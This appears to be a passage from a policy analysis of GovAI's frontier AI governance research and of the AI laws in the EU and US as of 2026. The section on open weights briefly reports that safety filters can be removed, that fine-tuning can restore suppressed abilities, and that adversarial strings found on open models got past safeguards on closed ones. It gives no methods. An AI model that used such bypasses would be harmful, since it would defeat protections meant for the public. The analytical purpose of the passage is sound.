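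Nobody can calculate from these cases how often evaluations miss a capability, because a miss is unknown until someone discovers it. A regulator could reasonably block a release because of a bad result, but would have much less reason to treat a good result as proof of safety. A licence based on a good result could encourage the overconfidence that Shevlane and colleagues feared.

### When restrictions are worth their cost

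A dangerous capability is usually useful for other things too, so finding one in a test does not settle what to do. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offered a way to think about the choice. It described a "Misuse Chain" in which someone acquires the capability, uses it and causes harm, and society then responds. For a phishing campaign, a government or company could restrict access to the language model, filter the emails, or prosecute the sender.

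Nearly every restriction also blocks some legitimate use, which they called the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. They expressed it as the product of two ratios:

- **Value ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- **Targetedness ratio** = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

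If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys. (At one point Anderljung and Hazell define targetedness the other way up, but their formula and reasoning both require this version.)

Suppose a model has 1,000 legitimate uses for every misuse, and a misuse does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is then 0.1. Suppose also that a filter blocks 26% of misuses and 9% of legitimate uses, the accuracy figures for a tool OpenAI had released to detect AI-written text. The targetedness ratio is about 2.9, so the product is 0.29 and the filter does more harm than good. It breaks even only when a misuse is about 350 times as harmful as a legitimate use is valuable. If a misuse is 10,000 times as harmful, the product is 29, and even a filter this inaccurate is well worth using.

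In this example, much depends on the size of the worst harms. Someone who thinks a frontier model could help cause a pandemic will accept very blunt restrictions that someone who expects mostly spam will reject, even if they agree about everything else. Nobody had good estimates of these quantities in 2023, which is the main weakness of the framework as a guide to policy. Anderljung and Hazell listed such estimates as a task for future research. In the meantime, they proposed judging the case for a restriction by whether later defences are inadequate, the potential harm is large, and a targeted restriction exists.

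They conceded that restricting capabilities is often "a blunt tool", because a developer knows little about what a user will do with an answer. For AI that can design toxins, they favoured restricting access, since society can do little to defend itself after an attack, but they thought controls on chemical ingredients and screening by synthesis companies were probably even more important. For targeted phishing, they expected better email defences to provide most of the protection. Their argument is therefore narrower than a general case for controlling powerful models, and it covers only intentional misuse, not accidents.

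### Releasing a model's weights

A developer that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine the model's behaviour, loses control of its safeguards. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that open release had been good for most software and most AI so far, but that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, at least at first.

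Seger and colleagues first argued that safeguards on published models are easy to remove. Users could disable the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a single line of code. People with the right skills can also train a published model further, without oversight, to restore abilities that its developer had suppressed. This costs far less than building a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, while a 750-word prompt cost at most 6 cents to run. Published weights can also help people bypass the safeguards on other companies' models. Researchers used two open models to develop strings of characters that overcame safeguards, and the same method worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

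Supporters of open release reply that publishing software usually helps people fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. To test whether this also holds for AI models, Seger and colleagues used an earlier analysis by Toby Shevlane and Dafoe of whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. In that analysis, the answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether each side can apply it, how many people will look for solutions, whether good solutions exist, and how easily they spread. Ordinary software does well on these criteria because a patch usually fixes the flaw and installs automatically. Flaws in AI models are often hard to trace and may have no complete fix. Users may also refuse a safety update because it stops them from doing something they want to do.

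The report uses a question from GovAI's earlier strategic research, whether a technology favours attack or defence, to support a rule about how an individual company should release its product. The report's main weakness is that the answer is uncertain. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative and said the balance between attack and defence would vary with the model, the use and the parts released. By their own first criterion, withholding a model also achieves less if a rival will soon publish an equally capable one. They therefore recommended a risk assessment for each model, including tests of what people could make it do with further training, and left open the possibility of publishing it later.

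Seger and colleagues also examined ways to keep some of the benefits of openness without publishing weights. A developer could release a model in stages, give researchers special access through an online interface, or let vetted partners download it. Under these arrangements, the developer decides who may study its product and may favour friendly researchers, so they suggested that an independent body could decide instead. They were less convinced that open release spreads power widely, because few outsiders can afford to train a leading model and the original developer can adopt other people's improvements.

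GovAI said the report formed the basis of a forthcoming OECD report and came up in the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

### Finding out who is training large models

These measures help only if a regulator knows that a model exists. Compute offered a possible way to find out because, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued, it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from few suppliers.

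Rough arithmetic shows why a large training run is hard to hide. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations as an example threshold. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, one chip would need about 8,000 years to reach it. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need around 29,000 chips, along with a large building and a great deal of electricity. Because chips are physical objects, a supplier can refuse to deliver them and a regulator can count them.

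Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed using those companies as a checkpoint. Banks already have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. Under the proposal, cloud providers would do the same for customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. Egan and Heim set out four tasks for the US government:

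1. Set a compute threshold that captures high-risk development and can change over time.
2. Tell providers what records to keep and which customers to report.
3. Build the capacity to design, run and enforce the scheme with industry.
4. Work with other countries so that their rules match.

This would give a regulator early notice of a training run and a way to stop it by having the provider cut off access. Anderljung and Hazell thought that many providers probably already checked their customers to comply with American trade restrictions.

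The main weakness of governing compute is that a given capability requires less and less of it. Seger and colleagues cited an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model could theoretically be trained for $450,000. Better chips and algorithms both contributed. Egan and Heim therefore wanted a threshold that could change. But a lower threshold covers more customers, so the scheme gradually loses the advantage of having only a few large projects to watch.

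Customer checks also have gaps. They do not cover companies that own their data centres, and a determined developer could evade them by splitting a training run among several providers. Egan and Heim accepted that the scheme would not address every risk and presented it as a complement to other rules. To limit the harms they had warned about, Sastry, Heim and colleagues recommended exempting small-scale computing and protecting users' privacy.

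### Extending the rules across borders

A licensing system in one country may push development to another. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify whether each country enforced them. National regulators would still oversee companies.

The proposal to certify jurisdictions was modeled on aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering efforts. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. Under the proposal, participating countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those jurisdictions.

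International agreements often fail because each member leaves the burden of punishing cheats to the others. Trager and colleagues suggested making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. Members would then enforce the rules by default, but the arrangement might unravel if one or two large markets left.

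In one version of the scheme, countries would license large models, the companies that train them and the data centres that host them. Data centres would have to account for their chips and refuse unlicensed projects, which would close some of the gaps in customer checks. In the example given, licences would be required for models trained with more than 10^24 operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 chips. About 290 of the chips assumed earlier could perform 10^24 operations in 100 days, so a developer could train a model that requires a licence in a data centre too small to need one. The thresholds were only illustrations, and Trager and colleagues noted that regulators might do better to define data centres by total computing power.

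Certification is the part of the supporting work closest to Dafoe's 2018 agenda. One of the agenda's models for ending a race was an agency that checks compliance and lets states impose sanctions for breaches. Certification acts on the same incentives, because a country that lowers its standards to attract developers would lose access to foreign markets.

The proposed international organisation's main weakness is that the leading states may not want it. Trager and colleagues observed that nuclear powers share an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas powerful states' interests in AI diverge more. Some might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets. Trager and colleagues therefore proposed that each government inspect its own companies, which reduces the opportunity for spying but relies on governments to be strict with firms they may regard as national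 assets. The organisation might also have to accept a standard from a leading state without hearing the technical reasons for it. They also suggested reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, and starting with a small group of countries if necessary.

The plan covers only civilian AI. It excludes systems built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work, so it would not stop two armies from rushing to deploy AI because they fear each other. Trager and colleagues thought military agreements were desirable but expected them to be slower and harder to reach. They hoped civilian rules would test methods that could later apply to armed forces.

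## Was licensing defensible, and what did legislators adopt instead?

Licensing was the most contested idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and by December 2026 neither the European Union nor the United States had adopted it. The EU and three American states had adopted milder parts of the scheme. Several objections to licences are much weaker against those rules.

### Large firms and capture

In June 2023, a month before *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They expected only a handful of companies to build the best models, which would create new dangers. If thousands of apps run on one model, a single security flaw affects all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same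 model, one person may be rejected everywhere. Kapoor and Narayanan regarded the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

They had some reason for suspicion. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and that Microsoft's president soon said something similar.

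Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that onerous AI licences could work as a partial ban. They drew on evidence from other industries, including a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market. That figure covers research and development as well as approval, so it is a poor guide to what an AI licence would cost. But established companies would plausibly bear the cost of a licence more easily than new ones.

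Anderljung and colleagues had conceded most of this in 2023. Their main reply was the compute threshold, since a company that can spend $100 million on a training run can probably afford to comply. The threshold protects small firms, but it does less for a challenger about to cross it and nothing about capture. Their safeguards against capture, such as stronger competition policy, would have to come from the same governments the companies were lobbying. Of all the objections to licensing, this one seems to have the weakest reply.

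### Open models and evasion

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that governments could not enforce licences. Malicious developers would ignore them, and as training became cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance of data centres. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. They concluded that licensing would help for a few years at most.

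Kapoor and Narayanan's example of a cheap and capable model was Falcon, an open language model whose developers trained it on 384 chips for 60 days. They put the cost at less than $1 million. But Falcon's developers would not have needed a licence under the threshold of 10^26 operations that Anderljung and colleagues gave as an example in 2023. Even on the generous assumption that each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, training Falcon took about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of that threshold.

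Developers of open models above the threshold cannot withdraw published weights or check who uses them, so they would struggle to satisfy a regulator that expects both. Guha and colleagues pointed out that openness also helps outsiders find faults, as it has in cybersecurity. Seger and colleagues had already argued that faults in AI models are often harder to fix than faults in ordinary software. The rule is meant to burden the open release of models that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would also burden the release of powerful models that turn out to be harmless, which is a real loss.

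The claims that licences are unenforceable and that they would crush competition are in tension, because the more developers evade licensing, the less it concentrates the market. They could both be partly true if honest newcomers obeyed the law while criminals and foreign companies did not.

Foreign evasion is the more serious problem. Guha and colleagues compared it to export controls, where governments controlled hardware because software was hard to track, and companies then altered their products to avoid the rules. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, likewise considered it broadly feasible for a country to regulate domestic use of AI, but saw structural limits on regulating development at the global frontier.

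If a licence delays a dangerous capability by three years, the value of the delay depends on whether hospitals, software companies and others use the time to prepare. Some GovAI researchers have moved towards the critics on this point. According to GovAI's summary, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The paper therefore proposes that societies also prepare to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses.

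### What a regulator would have to know

A licensing authority must decide in advance what counts as safe enough. Guha and colleagues compared this to crash tests, which work because engineers know what real crashes look like. But nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes it. Developers also update their models often, so the authority would have to decide which changes require a new application.

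The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a simpler version of these problems. It approved its first medical device with machine learning in 1995 and had approved 950 AI devices by August 2024. It has begun to explore plans that let a manufacturer make limited updates under the original approval. Guha and colleagues took this as evidence that regulators can build expertise, but doubted that the FDA's methods and timelines would suit frontier models. In 2018 its median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months, which is longer than the estimated seven-month lead of American models over Chinese ones cited earlier.

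*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) similarly argues that a simple version of FDA-style approval would fit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because no one can reliably estimate how likely the harms are.

The workload could also be heavy. GovAI's own researchers forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that developers will have trained 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. They warned that this many models could strain governments and burden a growing number of companies.

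The best reply is that governments can acquire at least some of the expertise, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done in testing frontier models for dangerous cyber skills. Guha and colleagues themselves suggested trial schemes in which companies and regulators test new products together before any licensing regime begins. But the objection still counts more against licences than against other rules, because a licence depends on proof of safety, and existing tests are poor at providing it.

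An American licensing law would also have to withstand legal challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs, but does not rule out regulation. Agencies would need clear authority from Congress, and the government would have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A licensing law would therefore need careful drafting, but these constraints do not make one impossible.

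### Is the model the right target?

Guha and colleagues doubted that restricting language models would do much to prevent bioweapons. They found that Wikipedia offered pointers much like those students had got from chatbots in a widely reported exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Smaller specialised models could already predict toxic chemicals. Guha and colleagues suggested that governments might do better to control laboratories and raw materials. They also recalled a similar alarm about synthetic biology in 2010, after which the predicted wave of amateur bioterrorism did not happen.

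This was a fair criticism of the evidence in 2023, but it has become weaker as models have improved. GovAI reports that its researchers asked biologists and forecasters when language models would reach certain capabilities, and found that models had already passed thresholds the experts had not expected until after 2030.

GovAI's Luca Righetti then estimated the harm such capabilities might cause. He considered a scenario in which AI let an extra 10% of people with a science degree make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. In his model, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on rare but enormous disasters. Eleven reviewers arrived at similar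 median estimates, but all with high uncertainty.

Even if these estimates are right, a licence may not be the best response. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might prevent the same attack at a lower cost, and Anderljung and Hazell made much the same point about toxins in 2023. But the estimates do make it harder to argue that the model is irrelevant.

### Compute as a measure of danger

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, became a leading critic of the compute threshold. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she concluded that such thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Neither the United States nor the European Union had justified the number it chose, and no deployed model had reached the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

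Hooker pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Better data and training methods explained much of the improvement. These comparisons are imperfect evidence about compute, which depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it for long enough. Still, the general point holds, because developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute each year.

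Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it more computing power to work through each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could let a model below a training threshold match models above it, though a model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times as much computing power per question. A threshold that counted this computing power would depend on how people use the model, which nobody knows when training ends.

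Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave GovAI's main reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted that compute thresholds are not sufficient and called them "one tool among many". They argued that compute correlates with capability and risk, and that outsiders can verify it early in a model's life. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first.

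Heim and Koessler make the stronger case about using thresholds as filters, and Hooker about using them to measure danger. How much a threshold's errors matter depends on what developers must do when a model exceeds it. A mistake creates some needless paperwork if the developer only has to file a report, but it could delay a harmless product for months if the developer has to wait for permission. Hooker proposed a threshold that moves with each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested something close to a moving threshold in their appendix.

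### The word "frontier"

Some critics objected to the term "frontier AI". Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called on readers to reject it. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) linked the metaphor to land grabs and gold rushes, which Americans had used to excuse exploitation.

The complaint about priorities is more important. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) quotes Jack Stilgoe, a participant in the British AI Safety Summit, who thought that the government had let industry set the agenda and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists harms it describes as more urgent, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing.

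The usual reply is that governments can do both. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* defends "frontier AI" as a useful name for the most advanced models of the day, but warns that AI governance should not cover only those models. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking ahead as long as people stick to possibilities they can reasonably understand.

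The EU's experience supports this reply, because its AI Act regulates both the most capable models and harmful uses such as discriminatory hiring software. Recent American politics gives the critics more support. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, released a draft law that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected. Such a law would increase oversight of frontier models but remove some protection against other harms.

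Together, the objections make a strong case against licensing the models of 2023, but Anderljung and colleagues had not proposed that. They argued that governments should prepare for licences in case the risks became severe enough, which was defensible. By 2026 the argument that frontier models were dangerous had become stronger, while regulatory capture and foreign competition remained about as serious as before.

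### The American federal government

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to turning the "visibility" part of the 2023 proposals into federal policy. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results, but not to get the government's approval. It also covered very large data centres.

President Trump ended the reporting rule when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that December he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

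In June 2026 Trump signed an order that restored some early government access to models, but made it voluntary. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days. It also suggests that companies may feel unable to refuse, because doing so could damage their reputations and bring scrutiny on national security grounds.

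The order expressly rules out using this framework to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, and so rejects the strongest option in the 2023 paper.

Congress has considered going further. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license companies before they deployed sophisticated general-purpose models, but the proposal did not become law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted AI companies to have a legal duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state laws. A blocking power is weaker than a licence if companies can release models without prior approval. The draft may not become law soon. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity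 for a Sensible Approach*, expected members of the new Congress to want strict AI rules, but any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation.

### How the EU attaches "systemic risk" to a model

The EU AI Act has gone further. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models carry "systemic risk" have extra duties. The classification works as follows:

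1. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models.
2. Regulators presume that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception.
3. The Commission can also put a model below that line into the class.

The third step closes a possible loophole, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one that is nearly as capable but falls below the compute threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that this may not work, because the Act also allows regulators to judge capabilities by benchmarks and other technical methods.

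The risk therefore attaches to a particular model because of what that model can do, unlike the "AI systemic risks" in Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators.

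The Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to report on it, but not to obtain a licence or wait for approval. The Commission can fine the developer and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. These powers resemble the supervisory authority that Anderljung and colleagues had described as a milder alternative to licensing.

### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required independent audits and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

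New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report a critical incident within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. New York has already opened registration for these companies. Guha and colleagues explain that registration, unlike licensing, mainly tells the government who is active.

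Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Guha and colleagues would probably approve of this approach. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of their article, favours incident reports and third-party audits because they let governments check companies' claims without hiring many more experts.

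None of the three state laws requires a licence. Compared with the proposals of 2023, the law at the end of 2026 looks like this:

| Proposal | EU | US federal government | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common safety standards | Adopted, with a voluntary code for the details | Voluntary only | Weakened: companies write their own frameworks |
| Reports to regulators | Adopted | Adopted in 2023, repealed in 2025 | Adopted, mainly for incidents |
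| Outside scrutiny of developers | Partly adopted through the code | Voluntary early access | Audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Penalties | Adopted | Not adopted | Adopted |
| Licences | Not adopted | Ruled out in the June 2026 order | Not adopted |

Legislators weakened the proposal most on standards. Anderljung and colleagues wanted experts and governments to develop common standards that companies would have to meet. The state laws mostly require a company to publish its own rules and be honest about following them, so a company with vague rules may find it easier to comply than one with demanding rules.

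### How much of this was GovAI's doing?

GovAI's clearest role was in Europe. Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair for drafting the part of the code of practice on models with systemic risk. Other staff gave the Commission's Joint Research Centre expert opinions on which models the Act should cover. But the Act was already law when work on the code began, and Anderljung was one of several chairs and vice-chairs. This is good evidence that a GovAI researcher helped shape how companies carry out their duties, but not that GovAI persuaded the EU to create those duties.

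In Britain, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote memos for officials and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Some staff later went on secondment to the AI Security Institute. These placements gave GovAI access to government, but Britain has not passed a frontier AI law in which the results could be seen.

The American evidence consists mostly of citations and comments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in testimony to the Senate less than three weeks after it came out. GovAI also advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and in 2024 Sam Manning and Anderljung commented on a proposed rule for the reports that Biden's order required. This shows that a witness found the paper useful and that GovAI tried to influence a rule, but not that any official changed anything as a result.

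Some of the similarities are only weak evidence of influence. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave 10^26 operations as an example, Biden's order used the same figure three months later, and SB 53 uses it too. The White House may have taken the figure from the paper, or both may have picked a round number just above the compute used to train the largest models of the time.

In its 2023 report, GovAI also says the American government was exploring identity checks for customers of cloud companies, a measure Egan and Heim had recommended that year. GovAI's supporting link is to an executive order from January 2021, so the government had the idea before they recommended it. In the policy sections of its 2024 and 2025 reports, GovAI does not claim to have helped draft the state laws.

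### What GovAI researchers recommend now

Since 2024, GovAI researchers have written more about how to supervise companies than about whether to license them. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues favoured starting with broad principles and described when regulators should replace them with more specific rules. Starting with principles answers part of the objection about ignorance, since a regulator can require a company to keep its models safe before anyone knows the best way to do it.

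Others worked on *safety cases*, structured arguments in which a developer uses evidence to show that its system is safe enough for a given use. One template sets out how a company could argue that a model is not good enough at cyberattacks to add much risk. A licensing authority could use safety cases, but so could a company's board or an auditor.

In 2025 a GovAI researcher described regulatory supervision as a potentially good way to manage risks while leaving room for innovation. Under this kind of system, which already applies to banks, officials monitor a company continuously and can respond as problems arise. A GovAI report on British policy proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for advanced AI. Other researchers designed third-party reviews of whether a company is following its own safety framework.

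Licensing no longer seems to be a priority for GovAI. Its accounts of its research in 2024 and 2025 do not mention licensing, and it expected much of its risk management team's work in 2026 to be about how companies can comply with the new laws in California, New York and the EU. The omission is only weak evidence that anyone there has rejected licensing, especially since GovAI presents its policy recommendations as the views of individual researchers. A supervisor could also acquire the power to grant licences later.

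## How large was the change in GovAI's output, and when did it begin?

About one in six of GovAI's listed publications from 2018 to 2021 was about AI models, the people who build them or the computing power they need, compared with about two in three from 2023 to 2025. GovAI chose the new direction in 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the publications followed in 2023. Research on politics and conflict continued for about two years but had almost disappeared from the lists by 2025.

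### The sorting rule

These figures come from the publication lists in GovAI's annual reports. Each publication goes into one class, according to its title and any summary that GovAI gave:

- **Politics and conflict:** relations between states, the distribution of power, and the vulnerability of whole societies. Ding's 2018 report on China belongs here.
- **Economics and labour:** growth, markets, jobs and ways of sharing the gains from AI, such as the Windfall Clause.
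- **Surveys and history:** surveys of opinion about AI, and studies of historical precedents such as the Baruch Plan.
- **Models and developers:** the safety, testing, release, misuse or regulation of AI systems, and the conduct of the people who build them.
- **Compute:** chips, data centres and rules based on computing power.
- **Other:** everything else, including cryptography and research on how AI systems could cooperate.

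The counts leave out blog posts, opinion articles, submissions to governments, and work by affiliates that GovAI listed separately. A paper that GovAI listed in two years counts toward both.

| Period | Politics and conflict | Economics and labour | Surveys and history | Models and developers | Compute | Other | Total | Models, developers and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10% |
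| 2019 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 15% |
| 2020 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 17 | 18% |
| 2021 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 17% |
| January 2023 to March 2024 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 37 | 65% |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 69% |
| 2025 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 28 | 68% |

The share of politics and conflict fell from 31% in the first four years to about 10% in the later periods. At first this was mainly because GovAI was publishing more. Between 2021 and the 2023 list, it added 20 papers on models, developers and compute, published two fewer on politics and conflict, and one more on economics. (The 2023 list covers 15 months, so the yearly rate for politics fell somewhat faster than this suggests.)

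GovAI grouped its publications by subject in 2021. The largest group was political science and international relations, with seven items, two of which had been listed as forthcoming the year before. Law and policy had six. GovAI's work was therefore more evenly split at that point than its reputation for great-power politics suggests, although two of the law and policy papers were about the ethics statements that a machine learning conference had asked researchers to write.

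GovAI also changed which work it promoted. In the 2021 report, Garfinkel highlighted a paper on cooperative AI, which had led to a $15 million foundation for research on the subject. The next list in the table covers January 2023 to March 2024 and is drawn from more than 60 outputs, including blog posts and policy advice. The three papers GovAI put at the top were the survey on practices at AGI labs, the report on open-sourcing and *Frontier AI Regulation*. All three are about what developers should do or what governments should require of them.

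### How far to trust the counts

Many papers fit two classes, and another reader would sort some of them differently. *Engines of Power* is about military power but uses historical evidence, and the survey of AGI labs' practices counts as a survey even though its subject is developers. But counting all six "other" papers from 2021 under models and developers would raise that year's combined share to only 42%. The change also appears without the compute papers, since papers on models and developers alone rose from 17% of the 2021 list to 43% of the 2023 list.

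Changes in the format of the annual reports are a bigger problem. Up to 2021, GovAI listed a selection of its affiliates' publications separately. The later lists combine everything its researchers "authored or contributed to", including papers led by people at other organisations. Some of the apparent change may therefore reflect whom GovAI's staff worked with. Some affiliates had also been studying developers for years. Two of the six affiliate publications in GovAI's 2019 report were OpenAI pieces, one announcing a language model and the other about cooperation between developers on safety.

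The lists for 2023 and 2024 overlap because both cover the first three months of 2024. Seven of the 29 papers in the 2024 list also appear in the 2023 list, two of them in earlier versions. Without those seven, the share of 2024 papers on models, developers and compute falls from 69% to 59%, which is still far above the 2021 share.

A count also gives a short working paper the same weight as the 53-page research agenda. The table omits 2022, so it shows only that the change came between the end of 2021 and the start of 2023. Individual documents from those years give a more precise date.

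### The work that came before ChatGPT

GovAI researchers were writing about rules for developers by 2019. That year Peter Cihon published a report on international standards for AI, in which he pointed out that leading AI research organisations were conspicuously absent from efforts to write them. Cihon also led GovAI's part in a joint submission to the US government on the same subject. In 2020, GovAI sent recommendations to the European Commission on its plans for AI regulation.

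*AI Policy Levers*, which Anderljung, Garfinkel, Dafoe and five others published in October 2021, reviewed the US government's existing tools for shaping how people research, develop and deploy AI. It described each tool's legal basis and past uses, and assessed whether the government could plausibly apply it to AI. The subject was practical, but the review was closer to a catalogue of options than to a proposal.

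These projects fit the GovAI representative's remark that the year or two before 2022 had brought more concrete advice, but they did not yet change the balance of GovAI's research. Work on models and developers made up 18% of the list in 2020 and 17% in 2021, so the counts do not support dating the change to before GovAI left Oxford.

The evidence is much stronger for 2022. On 5 January, Garfinkel wrote that GovAI planned to explore expanding its policy development work in the coming year. Eight days later, Toby Shevlane, who had joined GovAI as a researcher in 2019, published *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022). The paper described an alternative to releasing AI systems openly, in which developers control how people interact with them. For example, a company might keep a model on its own servers and let customers use it through an online interface, so that it can watch for misuse and block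 some requests. The following week, GovAI published a post on how labs should share large models. In April, another post argued that a planned American research facility should offer structured access to models as well as data and compute.

On 1 August 2022, GovAI announced its policy team. Anderljung wrote that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI labs should do "in the next few years". The team would begin with three "bets":

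1. **Compute governance**, including whether governments could use compute to monitor capabilities, restrict access to them and identify high-risk systems.
2. **Corporate governance**, including what leading labs could learn about managing risk from other industries.
3. **AI regulation**, including whether foundation models should be a target for regulators.

Much of the programme for 2023 already appeared here as questions. Anderljung also mentioned having outside experts examine the most powerful models, which became one of the minimum standards in *Frontier AI Regulation*. International politics was less prominent, though one example of how the team might work was to start from a desirable outcome, such as effective AI treaties, and ask what would make it more likely.

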